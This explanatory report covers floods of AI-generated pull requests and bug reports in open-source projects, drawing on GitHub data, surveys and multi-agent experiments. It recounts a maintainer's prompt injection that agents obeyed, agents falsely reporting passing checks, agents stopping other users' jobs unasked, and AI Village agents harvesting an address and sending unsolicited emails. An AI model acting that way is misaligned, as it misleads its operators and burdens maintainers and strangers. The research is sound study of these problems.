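# AI contribution floods in open source as an early case of agents burdening a shared commons

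## How large is the burden on maintainers?

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, reuse and change. Many projects accept changes from strangers, and the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide which ones to include. Since 2025, AI tools have made such changes much easier to produce, and some projects face a contribution flood, meaning more submissions than their maintainers can review.

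Nobody tracks how many hours maintainers spend on AI-generated submissions, but researchers can count the submissions. GitHub, which hosts most of the projects concerned, keeps a public record of the date, author and outcome of each pull request (a proposed code change, which a maintainer reviews and then merges or rejects) and each issue (a public bug report or feature request). Two academic teams studied that record in 2026. One estimated how far the traffic in 2025 departed from the level expected from the previous two years. The other searched for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning AI output that looks competent but takes little effort to make and has little value.

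### Traffic in 294 popular projects

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) made the estimate in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. They started from a public directory of projects that set aside easy tasks for newcomers and kept those with at least 5,000 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity. They then dropped projects that had fewer than 100 contributions a year, went more than six months without activity, or were founded after 2023. That left 294 repositories, including Kubernetes, Elasticsearch and Grafana. Between January 2023 and December 2025, these received 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from about 357,000 contributors, excluding accounts whose names mark them as bots.

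The difficulty is that nobody can observe a 2025 without AI tools, and no comparable group of projects escaped them. Afroz and colleagues therefore built the missing comparison, the counterfactual, out of each series' own past. They added up the activity by week and fitted a model known as a Bayesian structural time series to the weeks of 2023 and 2024. In its simplest form such a model has two equations:

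y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t)

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + η(t)

Here y(t) is the number of pull requests in week t, μ(t) is the unobserved underlying level, ε(t) is that week's noise, and η(t) is a small random change in the level from one week to the next. The researchers fitted the model to data from 2023 and 2024 to estimate the level and how much it normally varies. They then ran the model forward through 2025 without using any 2025 data, which produced a range of plausible values for each week. The effect is the observed count minus the projected count, averaged over the year. Because the method is Bayesian, it also gives a probability that the gap is more than ordinary variation, and the researchers accepted only results above 95%.

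They repeated the analysis for the merge rate (the share of pull requests that maintainers accept), for issues, and for the share of issues resolved. They also ran it separately for one-time contributors, who had sent exactly one pull request or issue to a repository, and for everyone else.

| Change in 2025 against the projection (Afroz and colleagues) | All contributors | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
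|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +6.80% | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Merge rate | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues | −8.12% | −12.40% | +4.00% (below the 95% threshold) |
| Share of issues resolved | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

The 6.8% rise amounts to about 520 additional pull requests a week, or some 27,000 over the year. Spread evenly, that would be fewer than two a week for each project, on top of the roughly 26 that the projection implies, but the increase was far from even. Kibana, a data dashboard from Elastic, received an average of 303 pull requests a week in 2023, 364 in 2024 and 545 in 2025. Its increase of 181 a week from 2024 to 2025 is about a third the size of the 520 added across the whole sample.

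The changes in merge rate are relative. For one-time contributors, the fall of 18.18% is about nine percentage points. Maintainers merged about two in five of their pull requests in 2025, rather than the roughly half expected from past patterns. This was the strongest effect that Afroz and colleagues found, and it fits the idea that the trouble comes from strangers who submit once and vanish. But one-time contributors account for only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week. Nearly all of the growth came from people who had submitted more than once, a group that includes both salaried engineers with hundreds of changes and newcomers with two written by a chatbot.

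The merge rate for all contributors fell by less than the rate for either group. This can happen only if the mix of contributors shifts towards the group with the higher rate, but the mix hardly changed because both groups grew by similar amounts. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the team fitted a separate model to each series, so the projections need not be consistent with each other. The small overall decline is best taken as showing only the direction of change. The decline among one-time contributors is large enough that considerable imprecision would not erase it.

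It is harder to tell how much of this is due to AI. Afroz and colleagues could not see whether a given contributor had used an AI tool. They chose 2025 as the dividing line because complaints on blogs, on Reddit and on a mailing list for open-source mentors converged that year, and because surveys suggested that AI assistance had become routine by then. Their estimate therefore also captures anything else that changed in 2025, including the growth of GitHub itself, which reported more developers and more merged pull requests. The model had no second series exposed to that growth but not to AI, which could have helped to separate the two. If the projection carries forward a level with no upward slope, a project that grows steadily will also show an "effect" in any year chosen as the dividing line. Kibana had already grown by a fifth in 2024.

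The team ran a placebo test, in which they pretended that the break had come in January 2024 and looked for an effect where there should have been none. They found none for pull requests, which makes steady growth a less convincing explanation of the later rise. The test failed for issues, where they found significant changes a full year before the supposed cause. Something was already affecting the number of issues, so the 8.12% shortfall in 2025 is weak evidence about AI in either direction.

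The number of issues also fell early in the year, then climbed steeply towards December as the share of resolved issues sank. Afroz and colleagues suggest that tools for writing code matured first and that tools for scanning code and reporting bugs followed. They may be right, but issues from the last weeks of 2025 had also had the least time to be resolved, which alone would lower the share.

The bot filter removed accounts with a bot marker in the name. It therefore excluded any coding agent (an AI system that carries out software tasks in many steps) working under such an account, but kept agents that used the ordinary logins of the people running them and so looked human. The 6.8% covers only accounts that appear human, so it may leave out some of the traffic that maintainers complain about most.

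### What maintainers themselves call slop

The data of Afroz and colleagues end in December 2025. The best evidence for the months since then comes from *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026), which does not rely on projections. Some maintainers rename or label pull requests that they regard as slop, and the researchers searched for these marks in 10,000 popular, mature repositories. They looked for titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", and for labels with these and similar terms, and got 1,959 hits. One of them read every hit and removed 173 false positives, such as those from projects in which "slop" means something else, which left 1,786.

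The first of these pull requests dates from July 2024, and there were hardly any for a year after that. Maintainers flagged 13 of the pull requests opened in September 2025, 50 of those opened in October, and 62 of those opened in January 2026. The monthly count peaked at 342 in May, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July, when the observation ended. More than half of all the cases fall in those last three months, so an analysis that stops in December 2025 misses most of them.

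All 1,786 flagged pull requests were in 76 of the 10,000 repositories. Half of those 76 repositories had four or fewer over the two years. Two projects together had about 42% of the total. Transformers, a machine-learning library from the company Hugging Face, had 454, and Click, a small Python library for building command-line programs, had 291.

The burden can therefore be modest on average but severe for some maintainers. A maintainer picked at random from the 10,000 projects would probably never have applied the label, while one from Transformers or Click would have encountered it hundreds of times. Raskin and colleagues conclude that the problem may be less serious for open source as a whole than it looks to the maintainers affected, but that those maintainers have good reason to feel overwhelmed. They suspect that popularity and the practice of tagging issues for outside contributors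 draw the submissions to particular projects.

The burden on the projects at the top is harder to reduce because the submissions come from so many people. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which appear only once. At Click, 256 people made the 291 flagged submissions. A project can ban a repeat submitter (the most prolific account in the data had 52 pull requests), but bans do little when nearly everyone submits only once.

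Maintainers merged 11 of the flagged pull requests, or 0.6%, and 27 were still open at the end. For comparison, Raskin and colleagues used a study of 166,884 pull requests from before the arrival of AI coding tools, in which maintainers had merged about 85%. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody expects to merge a pull request after labeling it slop. The more telling finding is that the flagged pull requests are ordinary in size, so maintainers cannot use size to identify slop. The median one has a single commit and touches two files, both the same as in the older data, and changes 37 lines. A few that change many thousands of lines raise the averages.

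Half of the unmerged pull requests were closed within about six hours, and pull requests in the older data also usually took less than a day. These times include waiting, so they don't measure how much work maintainers did. A pull request may sit untouched overnight and then take two minutes to handle, or it may take up most of the six hours. Maintainers did most of the clearing themselves, applying 97.5% of the flags and closing 90% of the pull requests by hand, while bots closed 5.9%.

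The reasons maintainers gave hint at the effort involved. Some were quick to establish, such as a failed build (42 cases) or missing proof of testing (67). Others required understanding the code first. Maintainers judged that 122 submissions made no sense, 92 added nothing of value and 64 left the underlying problem unfixed. In 76 cases, another open pull request already contained the change. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, 339 of which came from Transformers and Click. Raskin and colleagues think fatigue could explain the silence, though a policy of not answering could also explain it.

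These counts are a minimum, because they omit projects that close slop without a label or under another name, as well as submissions deleted before the search. Seven of the pull requests disappeared between the team's first collection and its closer reading. The label also depends on a maintainer's hunch, so it may include clumsy work by human beginners. Part of the steep rise in 2026 may reflect a change in naming, because "AI slop" became a catchphrase in the same period and maintainers who had long been closing such pull requests may only then have started using the term.

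### Why surveys give much higher figures

Maintainers report a larger burden in surveys. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), published in October and sponsored by Red Hat, estimated that one in four incoming pull requests was slop. The estimate was 31% for projects with more than 50 contributors, according to Rudra's *Red Hat Funded a Report* (2026). Of all maintainers surveyed, 59% had seen contributions increase. In the large projects, 69% had, and 64% said reviews now took longer.

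A share of one in four is hard to reconcile with the counts from GitHub. The 294 projects studied by Afroz and colleagues received roughly 8,000 pull requests a week in 2025, and a quarter of that would be 2,000. Raskin and colleagues found fewer than 80 flagged pull requests a week across 10,000 projects, even at the 2026 peak. Missing labels alone probably don't explain so large a gap. The 2025 data on volume and merge rates also suggest a lower share. Volume did not grow by a third, and the overall merge rate did not fall by about a quarter, as would have happened if worthless pull requests had been added to the usual ones until they made up a quarter of the total.

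Timing may be part of the explanation, since the survey came out in October 2026, after the sharp rise that Raskin and colleagues recorded. The survey's method is surely another part. Rudra points out that the figure is an estimate by 111 respondents, not a count. The foundation recruited them through its newsletters, social media and partners such as Red Hat, and people with a grievance are more likely to fill in a form about AI. An average over respondents also gives a small, badly hit project the same weight as a huge one. Maintainers may even count as slop a weak pull request that they helped improve and eventually merged. The survey is good evidence that many maintainers feel the pressure and that those in large projects feel it more, but it is a poor measure of volume.

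Large projects have not coped better, although they have more people to share the reviewing. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a post with the same title as the survey, attributes the longer reviews to submissions that look clean but lack proper testing or an understanding of how the project fits together. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) adds that more maintainers said newcomers now need extra mentoring than said they need less. However, three in four maintainers use AI tools to help vet contributions, and respondents who work with AI estimated that it cut their reviewing time by more than 40%. The survey does not calculate the net effect, so a maintainer may well review each change faster and still spend more time reviewing each week.

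### Hours and exhaustion

Estimates of hours exist mainly for security reports, which maintainers cannot dismiss as easily as an unwanted feature. The most widely quoted estimate appears in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. In it, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, said that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and that some now got hundreds at once. He added that if each report takes a maintainer two to eight hours of unpaid time, it becomes a burden. His estimate was conditional and not based on recorded hours. At that rate, a hundred reports would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty weeks of full-time work.

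Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the organisation behind Ruby's package manager RubyGems, gave the trade publication LeadDev a much lower figure. Haught said that 20 to 50 reports in a week could fill a whole day, where the job had once taken about 15 minutes, and that the volume had grown tenfold. Assuming an eight-hour day, each report takes 10 to 24 minutes and the total time has grown about thirtyfold. Each report therefore takes roughly three times as long as before, which makes sense if, as Haught said, many of them look valid at first.

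The two estimates differ by a factor of roughly five to fifty. They probably describe different jobs. Haught's covers sorting reports that turn out to be worthless, while Robinson's may cover fully investigating one that might be real. A false report may need either, depending on how convincing it is. According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid security reports at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. At one in twenty, the project received 19 false reports for every true one. Handling them would waste three to eight hours per real flaw by Haught's estimate, and 38 to 152 hours by Robinson's. The slop at curl has since stopped, and Zorz reports that by April 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, was receiving a growing number of good reports instead. There is no comparable estimate, even a rough one, for ordinary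 pull requests.

Burnout is harder still to measure. In the Linux Foundation survey, 63% of maintainers in large projects named burnout as a concern and 60% named the quality of contributions, as Rudra reports. These maintainers were a subgroup of a small sample, so a few different answers would have reversed the order. Maintainers who worry about burnout also aren't necessarily suffering from it. Burnout was already a problem before the flood of AI contributions. In Sonar's *maintainer burnout is real*, an earlier survey of maintainers, 44% gave burnout as a reason for quitting or thinking about it, behind other priorities in life and work (54%) and loss of interest (51%).

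The character of the work may matter to maintainers as much as its quantity. Axios quoted Stenberg describing a "serious mental toll", and the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* lists the exhaustion of the team behind Godot, a game engine, as an AI incident. RedMonk, an analyst firm, quotes Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, whose main worry was for maintainers who deal with false reports alone and do not know how common such reports have become. Fifteen maintainers who met at the EuroPython conference in 2026 talked for more than two hours about AI tools, and *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that they kept coming back to the loss of human connection. Several people on the mentors' mailing list that Afroz and colleagues read said that a beginner's mistakes used to show a reviewer what the beginner had misunderstood,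 and that helping was part of the pleasure. One mentor now felt that reviewing had become "free work for robots". This kind of strain does not depend on volume, and thirty minutes of such work may do more to drive a volunteer away than three hours of the old kind.

It is unknown whether the burden has driven many maintainers away. Almost the only evidence is a remark on the same mailing list that several groups under the Python umbrella were taking a year off because of burnout. Surveys are of little help because they reach people through projects where they are still active and miss those who have left. Researchers could learn more from GitHub's records by tracking when people who regularly review and merge changes stop doing so, and comparing badly affected projects with quiet ones before and after the middle of 2025. Neither Afroz and colleagues nor Raskin and colleagues set out to do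 this. The comparison would need a sizeable group of projects, since maintainers also leave for other reasons, such as a new job, a new child or boredom.

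## How much of the flood comes from autonomous agents?

Maintainers usually cannot tell whether a person copied a chatbot's answer into a pull request or an agent produced it on its own. In the second case, the agent finds the project, writes the change and submits it while its operator, the person or organisation that set it running, is doing something else. Counts of traffic and of slop labels do not separate the two cases. In March 2026 one maintainer found a way to get some of the agents to identify themselves.

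### A note addressed to agents

The awesome-mcp-servers project is a popular GitHub list of servers that connect AI models to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Developers open a pull request to add their server to the list. The maintainer, punkpeye, had reviewed and closed more than 2,000 of these by hand in a year. Early in 2026, new pull requests rose from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more, and their descriptions began to sound templated, as the maintainer recounts in Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem*. Someone in a chat about the problem jokingly suggested a prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an AI system will read.

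The maintainer took up the suggestion and added a note to the contribution guide promising automated agents a fast track if they put three robot emojis at the end of the pull request title. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis. The maintainer suspected that agents had also written 8 of the other 19 without following the instruction, though this was the same kind of hunch as a slop label. Including those 8 would bring the total to 29 of 40, or just over 70%.

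An emoji in the title shows that whoever or whatever wrote the title had seen the note. Most likely, an AI system read the guide and followed the note. A few people may have added the emoji themselves to get the fast track, since the guide was public. An agent that never opened the guide, or that ignored instructions found in files, would not have added the emoji.

The mark is much weaker evidence of how closely people supervised the agents. An operator could have chosen the list, told the agent to submit a project to it, and read the draft before it went out. That operator would probably have noticed three robots in the title, but may have left them in for the promised quick merge. Other details suggest that some agents had little oversight. Some reported that checks had passed when the checks had not, which an attentive operator could have caught. At least one agent completed the whole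 validation process that the list requires, signing up on Glama's website and configuring a software build there.

The result does not carry over to open source in general. People who submit to this list build tools for AI agents, so they are more likely than other developers to have one available. Adding an entry requires no knowledge of anyone else's code and brings the submitter publicity. "Submit my project to popular lists" is a very easy task to give an agent, which can repeat it for dozens of lists. The maintainer also ran the test because many submissions already seemed to come from agents, and reported only one day of results. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, agents had written "a big chunk" of AutoGPT's about 150 open pull requests in May, but AutoGPT is also an AI project. Putting the same note in the guide of a database or a compiler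 would be a better test.

### What the datasets count

Researchers count agents across GitHub by searching for traces the tools leave behind. Most use the AIDev dataset, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) built in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* from searches for five agents. The first version covered data up to 22 June 2025.

| Agent | Trace used to find it | Pull requests found | Of these, in projects with at least 500 stars | Merge rate in those projects |
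|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starting with "codex/" | 411,621 | 2,686 | 65.3% |
| Devin | Its own bot account | 24,893 | 2,729 | 48.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starting with "copilot/", plus account name | 16,531 | 1,462 | 38.2% |
| Cursor | Branch name starting with "cursor/" | 1,981 | 144 | 51.4% |
| Claude Code | The line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 1,509 | 101 | 52.5% |
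| None of the above | No trace found | not counted | 6,628 (a sample) | 76.8% |

Less than six weeks later, the total had doubled. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reports 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025.

GitHub's own figures for 2026 are far larger. Agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of all pull requests in September, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The September total was 110 million, about six times the March total, which implies around 18 million in March. But *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a GitHub figure of more than 17 million a month for June. Either agents' output barely changed from March to June and then grew sixfold in three months, or GitHub made the two counts differently. "First draft" is also a loose category, because a person may have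 asked for the draft, rewritten half of it and submitted the result.

Very few of the pull requests in AIDev went to projects with many users. In the June 2025 version, 1.6% were in projects with at least 500 stars, and in the August version, 3.6% were in projects with more than 100. Most of the rest went to small or private-purpose repositories that had no volunteers to review them.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found the same pattern among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Depending on the group, they opened between 64% and 76% of their pull requests in repositories they owned. Hua also checked who had merged 2,019 of the pull requests, about half of which came from people with no public connection to the repository. In 95% of cases, the person who opened the pull request also merged it, and in 90% no other account had approved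 the change. Most of these developers were therefore using pull requests to manage their own work. Merging code requires permission from the project, so many of the apparent outsiders must have had access that GitHub does not display.

Merge rates are a poor guide to how maintainers receive agents' work, because submitters often merge their own pull requests. More than 90% of the pull requests in Hua's main groups were merged within a week, mostly by the people who had opened them. The AIDev figures for popular projects are closer to what a stranger submitting a pull request would experience, but they also include self-merges. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter had merged 77.5% of the accepted agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of the accepted human ones. If researchers could exclude self-merged pull requests, the gap in merge rates between agents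 and people would probably be wider in many projects.

The rates from mid-2025 are also out of date. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) put the chance of a merge at 84.3% for Claude's pull requests and 73.5% for Codex's, after statistical adjustment. Better models and a different mix of projects may each explain part of the rise over the table's figures.

Reviewers have begun to look at agents' pull requests more often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gave each repository equal weight, so that the largest would not dominate, and found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% in February 2026. The rate for people is about 14%, so agents' pull requests now take up reviewers' time about as often as people's do. The median time to merge rose from roughly 20 minutes to two or three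 hours.

### Agents behind personal accounts

All of these counts miss agents that leave no trace, and many leave none. An agent that runs on a developer's own computer uses that developer's login, so GitHub records the developer as the author. The only sign of the agent may be a line of text that the tool adds by default. Users can often switch that line off, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out, and Codex does not sign its commits (the saved sets of changes that make up a pull request).

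*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) measured how much a search can miss. The study searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: bot accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags added to an author's name, and configuration files. By October 2025, it could attribute 850,157 commits to Claude Code. A search for Claude Code's bot account alone would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The total is a minimum because it excludes every commit whose author had removed the signature. GitHub Copilot had left configuration files in 92,276 projects by the end of 2024 but signed fewer than 0.5% of commits.

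Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev and found that the two hardly overlapped. Codex had opened more pull requests than any other agent but was almost absent from the commits, while Claude Code showed the reverse. AIDev missed 79% of the projects where they had found Claude Code commits. A researcher who relied on pull requests alone would conclude that Codex was nearly the only agent on GitHub in mid-2025.

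A software firm can check its own records more thoroughly, because it has the agents' logs. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that 229 of 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a London startup, carried an agent marker. Another 428 had no marker and came from the account of Manji, who leads the engineering team. Manji could check 342 of these against saved transcripts and found that an agent had opened 330. A search for markers would therefore have found only about a third of the agents' pull requests. The firm relies on agents far more than most open-source projects do, so the proportion will differ elsewhere, but the same kind of undercount happens wherever an agent uses a person's account.

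Open source contributors who expect a project to reject an agent's work also have a motive to hide their use of one, and they can remove the agent's signature in seconds. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that 88 of 118 AI policies in popular projects require a human in the loop. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 13.8% of the policies it covered ban autonomous agents.

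The hidden agents also distort comparisons. The 76.8% merge rate in the last row of the table is for pull requests with no known trace of an agent, so the "human" group includes some unmarked agents. By 2026 their number may be large. If agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September and these were a little over 40% of the total, the rest numbered as many as 165 million, up from about 90 million in March. People are unlikely to have nearly doubled their output in six months. New users may explain some of the growth, but much of the rest probably came from agents that GitHub did not recognise.

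### Do agents need a careless operator?

Each of these agents has an operator who gave it a task and an account. Better-behaved operators would end the flood if it exists only because some are careless or selfish, but not if agents crowd a shared resource even when every operator's request is reasonable. Researchers can't tell which is true from GitHub's records, but they can set up groups of agents, give them ordinary requests and watch what happens to the resource.

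An early experiment of this kind was GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, five agents fished a lake that held at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch and could discuss it, and the remaining stock then doubled, up to the limit. Starting from a full lake, they could therefore catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without depleting it. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the fish population collapsed. Most models of the time emptied the lake, and the best one preserved the resource for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues concluded that the agents failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of each catch on the group. Agents did better when the prompt had them consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

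Those models are long obsolete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested much newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and replaced the abstract game with 77 office-like scenarios in four settings. Each agent served one user with a legitimate request, and all the users needed the same limited resource. The study compared teams of these agents, some able to exchange messages and some not, with a single coordinating agent that received everyone's requests and acted for them all.

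In one setting, 4 to 16 scientists each gave an agent a list of computing jobs to run overnight on a shared budget. The budget covered only part of the demand. In one example, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but the budget was 100 million. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the value achievable under the best possible plan. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, teams that could talk scored 30%, and silent teams scored 7%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32%, 12% and 2%. Low scores were associated with using tokens on jobs that never finished.

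Greed explains little of this. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs, without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Nobody had the job of deciding which work mattered most, so the budget went to low-value work or went unused.

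In the setting closest to open source, four users each wanted a pull request repaired and merged before a deadline. Their agents shared one or two test machines that could not process everything in time. Teams merged 81% of the achievable value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinator. Teams closed the gap, reaching 97%, once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent announced which pull request to drop.

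These results show that crowding can happen even when no operator is careless. They don't show that agents are worse than people, because Paliskara and colleagues never had a group of people share the same budget or test machines. The coordinator is also a demanding standard because it has full information about what every user wants, and no such coordinator exists for strangers who send changes to Click or Transformers. In the experiments, the users who share the resource also suffer when it runs out, whereas in open source most of the burden falls on reviewers, who have no agent acting for them.

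Agents can also overuse a resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. Once they learned that one service had completed a job, all nine remaining agents sometimes chose it and left the other idle. Splitting up could have completed eight jobs, and choosing at random, with an 81% chance of picking the busier service, would have completed 7.29 on average. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, which can overload one resource and leave another unused. Something similar may happen when thousands of people ask a few models to find a good project to contribute to. That would fit Raskin and colleagues' finding that flagged pull requests were concentrated in a few projects, although people could produce the same pattern simply by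 choosing popular projects.

Another explanation is what an agent regards as its job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. The teams' programs caught a smaller share than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and by about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but by only about one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with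 Opus 4.1.

Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, and to repair it when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, the single agent's estimated advantage was 24 percentage points before accounting for these three behaviours and 4 points after, so the behaviours explain about 84% of it. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving every agent a written safety specification reliably helped, but having the agents review each other's work did not. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smaller (3 to 17 points) and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it.

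The comparison with open source is loose. Each team worked together on one task for a single operator, all of the models came from Anthropic, and there was no shared resource to exhaust. But an agent assigned to fix an issue and open a pull request is in a similar position to one of the eight coders. The reviewers' queue is outside its assignment, and the task doesn't call for it to check the queue unless the operator mentions it.

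### Emails from the AI Village

In AI Village, a public experiment run by the organisation Sage, AI agents pursue open-ended goals on their own computers while anyone can watch. Gizmodo reports that the goal on 25 December 2025 was to perform "random acts of kindness". Several agents began sending thank-you emails to well-known programmers. By AI Village's own account, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents took the goal to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers".

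One recipient was Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and responded furiously in public. The programmer Simon Willison went through the logs and found that Claude Opus 4.5 had obtained Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a commit on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It had then written the message in an ordinary Gmail window over several sessions. After complaints from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, the agents switched to designing a system in which people could opt in to receive kindness.

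No operator asked for mass email, and the agents had nothing to gain from it. But Sage chose a vague goal and gave the agents working email accounts without a rule against writing to strangers. Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals. Without more specific instructions, the agents chose an approach that took them little effort but took up some of the attention of hundreds of people. They corrected it only after recipients objected.

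### Evidence about agents and about people

Operators seem to have played a larger part in most of the flood than they did in the AI Village. The agents at awesome-mcp-servers apparently did what their operators wanted, which was to get a project onto a list. The timing also suggests that people's decisions mattered. AIDev already contained more than 900,000 agent pull requests by August 2025, when maintainers had labeled hardly any as slop. Agents had been opening pull requests for months, mostly in their operators' own repositories, before the labels became common. Part of the delay may be because the word "slop" took time to spread, but more people must also have started using these tools on other people's projects.

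The accounts in the study by Raskin and colleagues fit this reading. Most of them appear only once, whereas an agent left to run for weeks would probably have submitted more than one pull request. The evidence is weak, since an operator can open new accounts and most of an agent's submissions may not have been labeled. Still, the flood looks more like the work of many people who each tried a tool once than of a few agents running continuously.

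Supervision does seem to affect whether agent pull requests are merged. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) sorted them by whether the commit data named a person or an agent. About 48% were merged when only agents were named, 64% when an agent wrote the change and a person committed it, and 82% when a person was named in both roles. People may have stepped in mainly when a change already looked promising, so supervision may not explain the whole difference. The middle group is also small, with 336 pull requests.

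The flood is therefore good evidence of what people do when contributing takes almost no effort, but weaker evidence of what agents do on their own. The experiments and the AI Village emails suggest that agents make the problem worse because they rarely consider burdens outside their assignment unless someone tells them to. A person who spends a weekend on a patch may at least wonder whether the maintainer wants it. Nobody can yet measure how much of the flood had no such person involved. Manji could trace who had opened a pull request only because the agents' transcripts were still on the computer, and even those often did not show whether a person had decided to open it.

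## Is this a tragedy of the commons?

People who send pull requests, and operators whose agents send them, leave most of the checking to someone else. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to someone other than the person who caused it. Some researchers go further and call the contribution flood a tragedy of the commons. A commons is a resource that many people use and can overuse, together with the community and rules that manage it. Calling the flood a tragedy implies that reasonable choices by individuals will ruin the resource unless somebody limits its use.

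### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the loss from the extra grazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. With ten herdsmen, he gains about 1 and loses about a tenth. Each herdsman makes the same calculation and keeps adding animals until the pasture fails, even if none of them is malicious or careless.

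Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, apply the argument to software. The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Hardin's example | Open source |
|---|---|
| Herdsman | Contributor, or the operator of a coding agent |
| Pasture | Reviewer capacity, the time and expertise available to assess contributions |
| Cattle | Submissions |
| Proceeds of a sale | A merged change, a fuller contribution record or a bounty |
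| Overgrazing | Slower reviews, missed defects and tired reviewers |

Their evidence comes mainly from an earlier study of 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". In one post, a team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. People who use the phrase are likely to be annoyed already, so the posts show how work shifts to reviewers but not how often this happens. A better example is the Linux kernel's security mailing list, where different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Each report may have been reasonable on its own, like each cow added to a shared pasture, but Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

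The analogy is weaker for strangers to a project. Herdsmen depend on the pasture they ruin, but most of the people behind the flagged pull requests at Click would lose little if its maintainers gave up. They are closer to the polluters in Hardin's other example. A factory owner discharges waste into a river because treating the waste would cost more than the owner's share of the damage. A contributor who skips testing makes the same calculation and leaves the testing to the reviewer. Hardin thought fences could protect a pasture but not a river, so laws or taxes would have to make treating waste cheaper than dumping it.

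### An illustrative model

A small model shows why cheaper submissions can do so much damage. All its numbers are invented, and every cost and benefit is in hours of work. Let p be the chance that a maintainer who reviews a change will merge it. If submitting costs the operator c and a merge is worth b, submitting pays when

p > c/b

If a review costs r and a merged change is worth V to the project, reviewing pays when

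p > r/V

If b = 20, r = 1 and V = 10, a change is worth reviewing when p is above 0.1. When a submission takes four hours, the operator's threshold is 4/20 = 0.2, so operators submit only changes that are worth reviewing. If an agent cuts the time to six minutes (0.1 hours), the threshold falls to 0.005. A change with p = 0.01 is then worth submitting but not worth reviewing.

The "golden rule" in LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, which governs contributions to a large compiler project, is that a contribution should be worth more than the time its review takes. This amounts to the second inequality. According to the policy, maintainers used to review almost anything, because posting a change was a sign of interest from a possible long-term contributor. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) describes the effort that contributing used to take as a filter, since many attempts never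 became submissions. In the model, the four hours did this filtering, which reviewers now have to do themselves.

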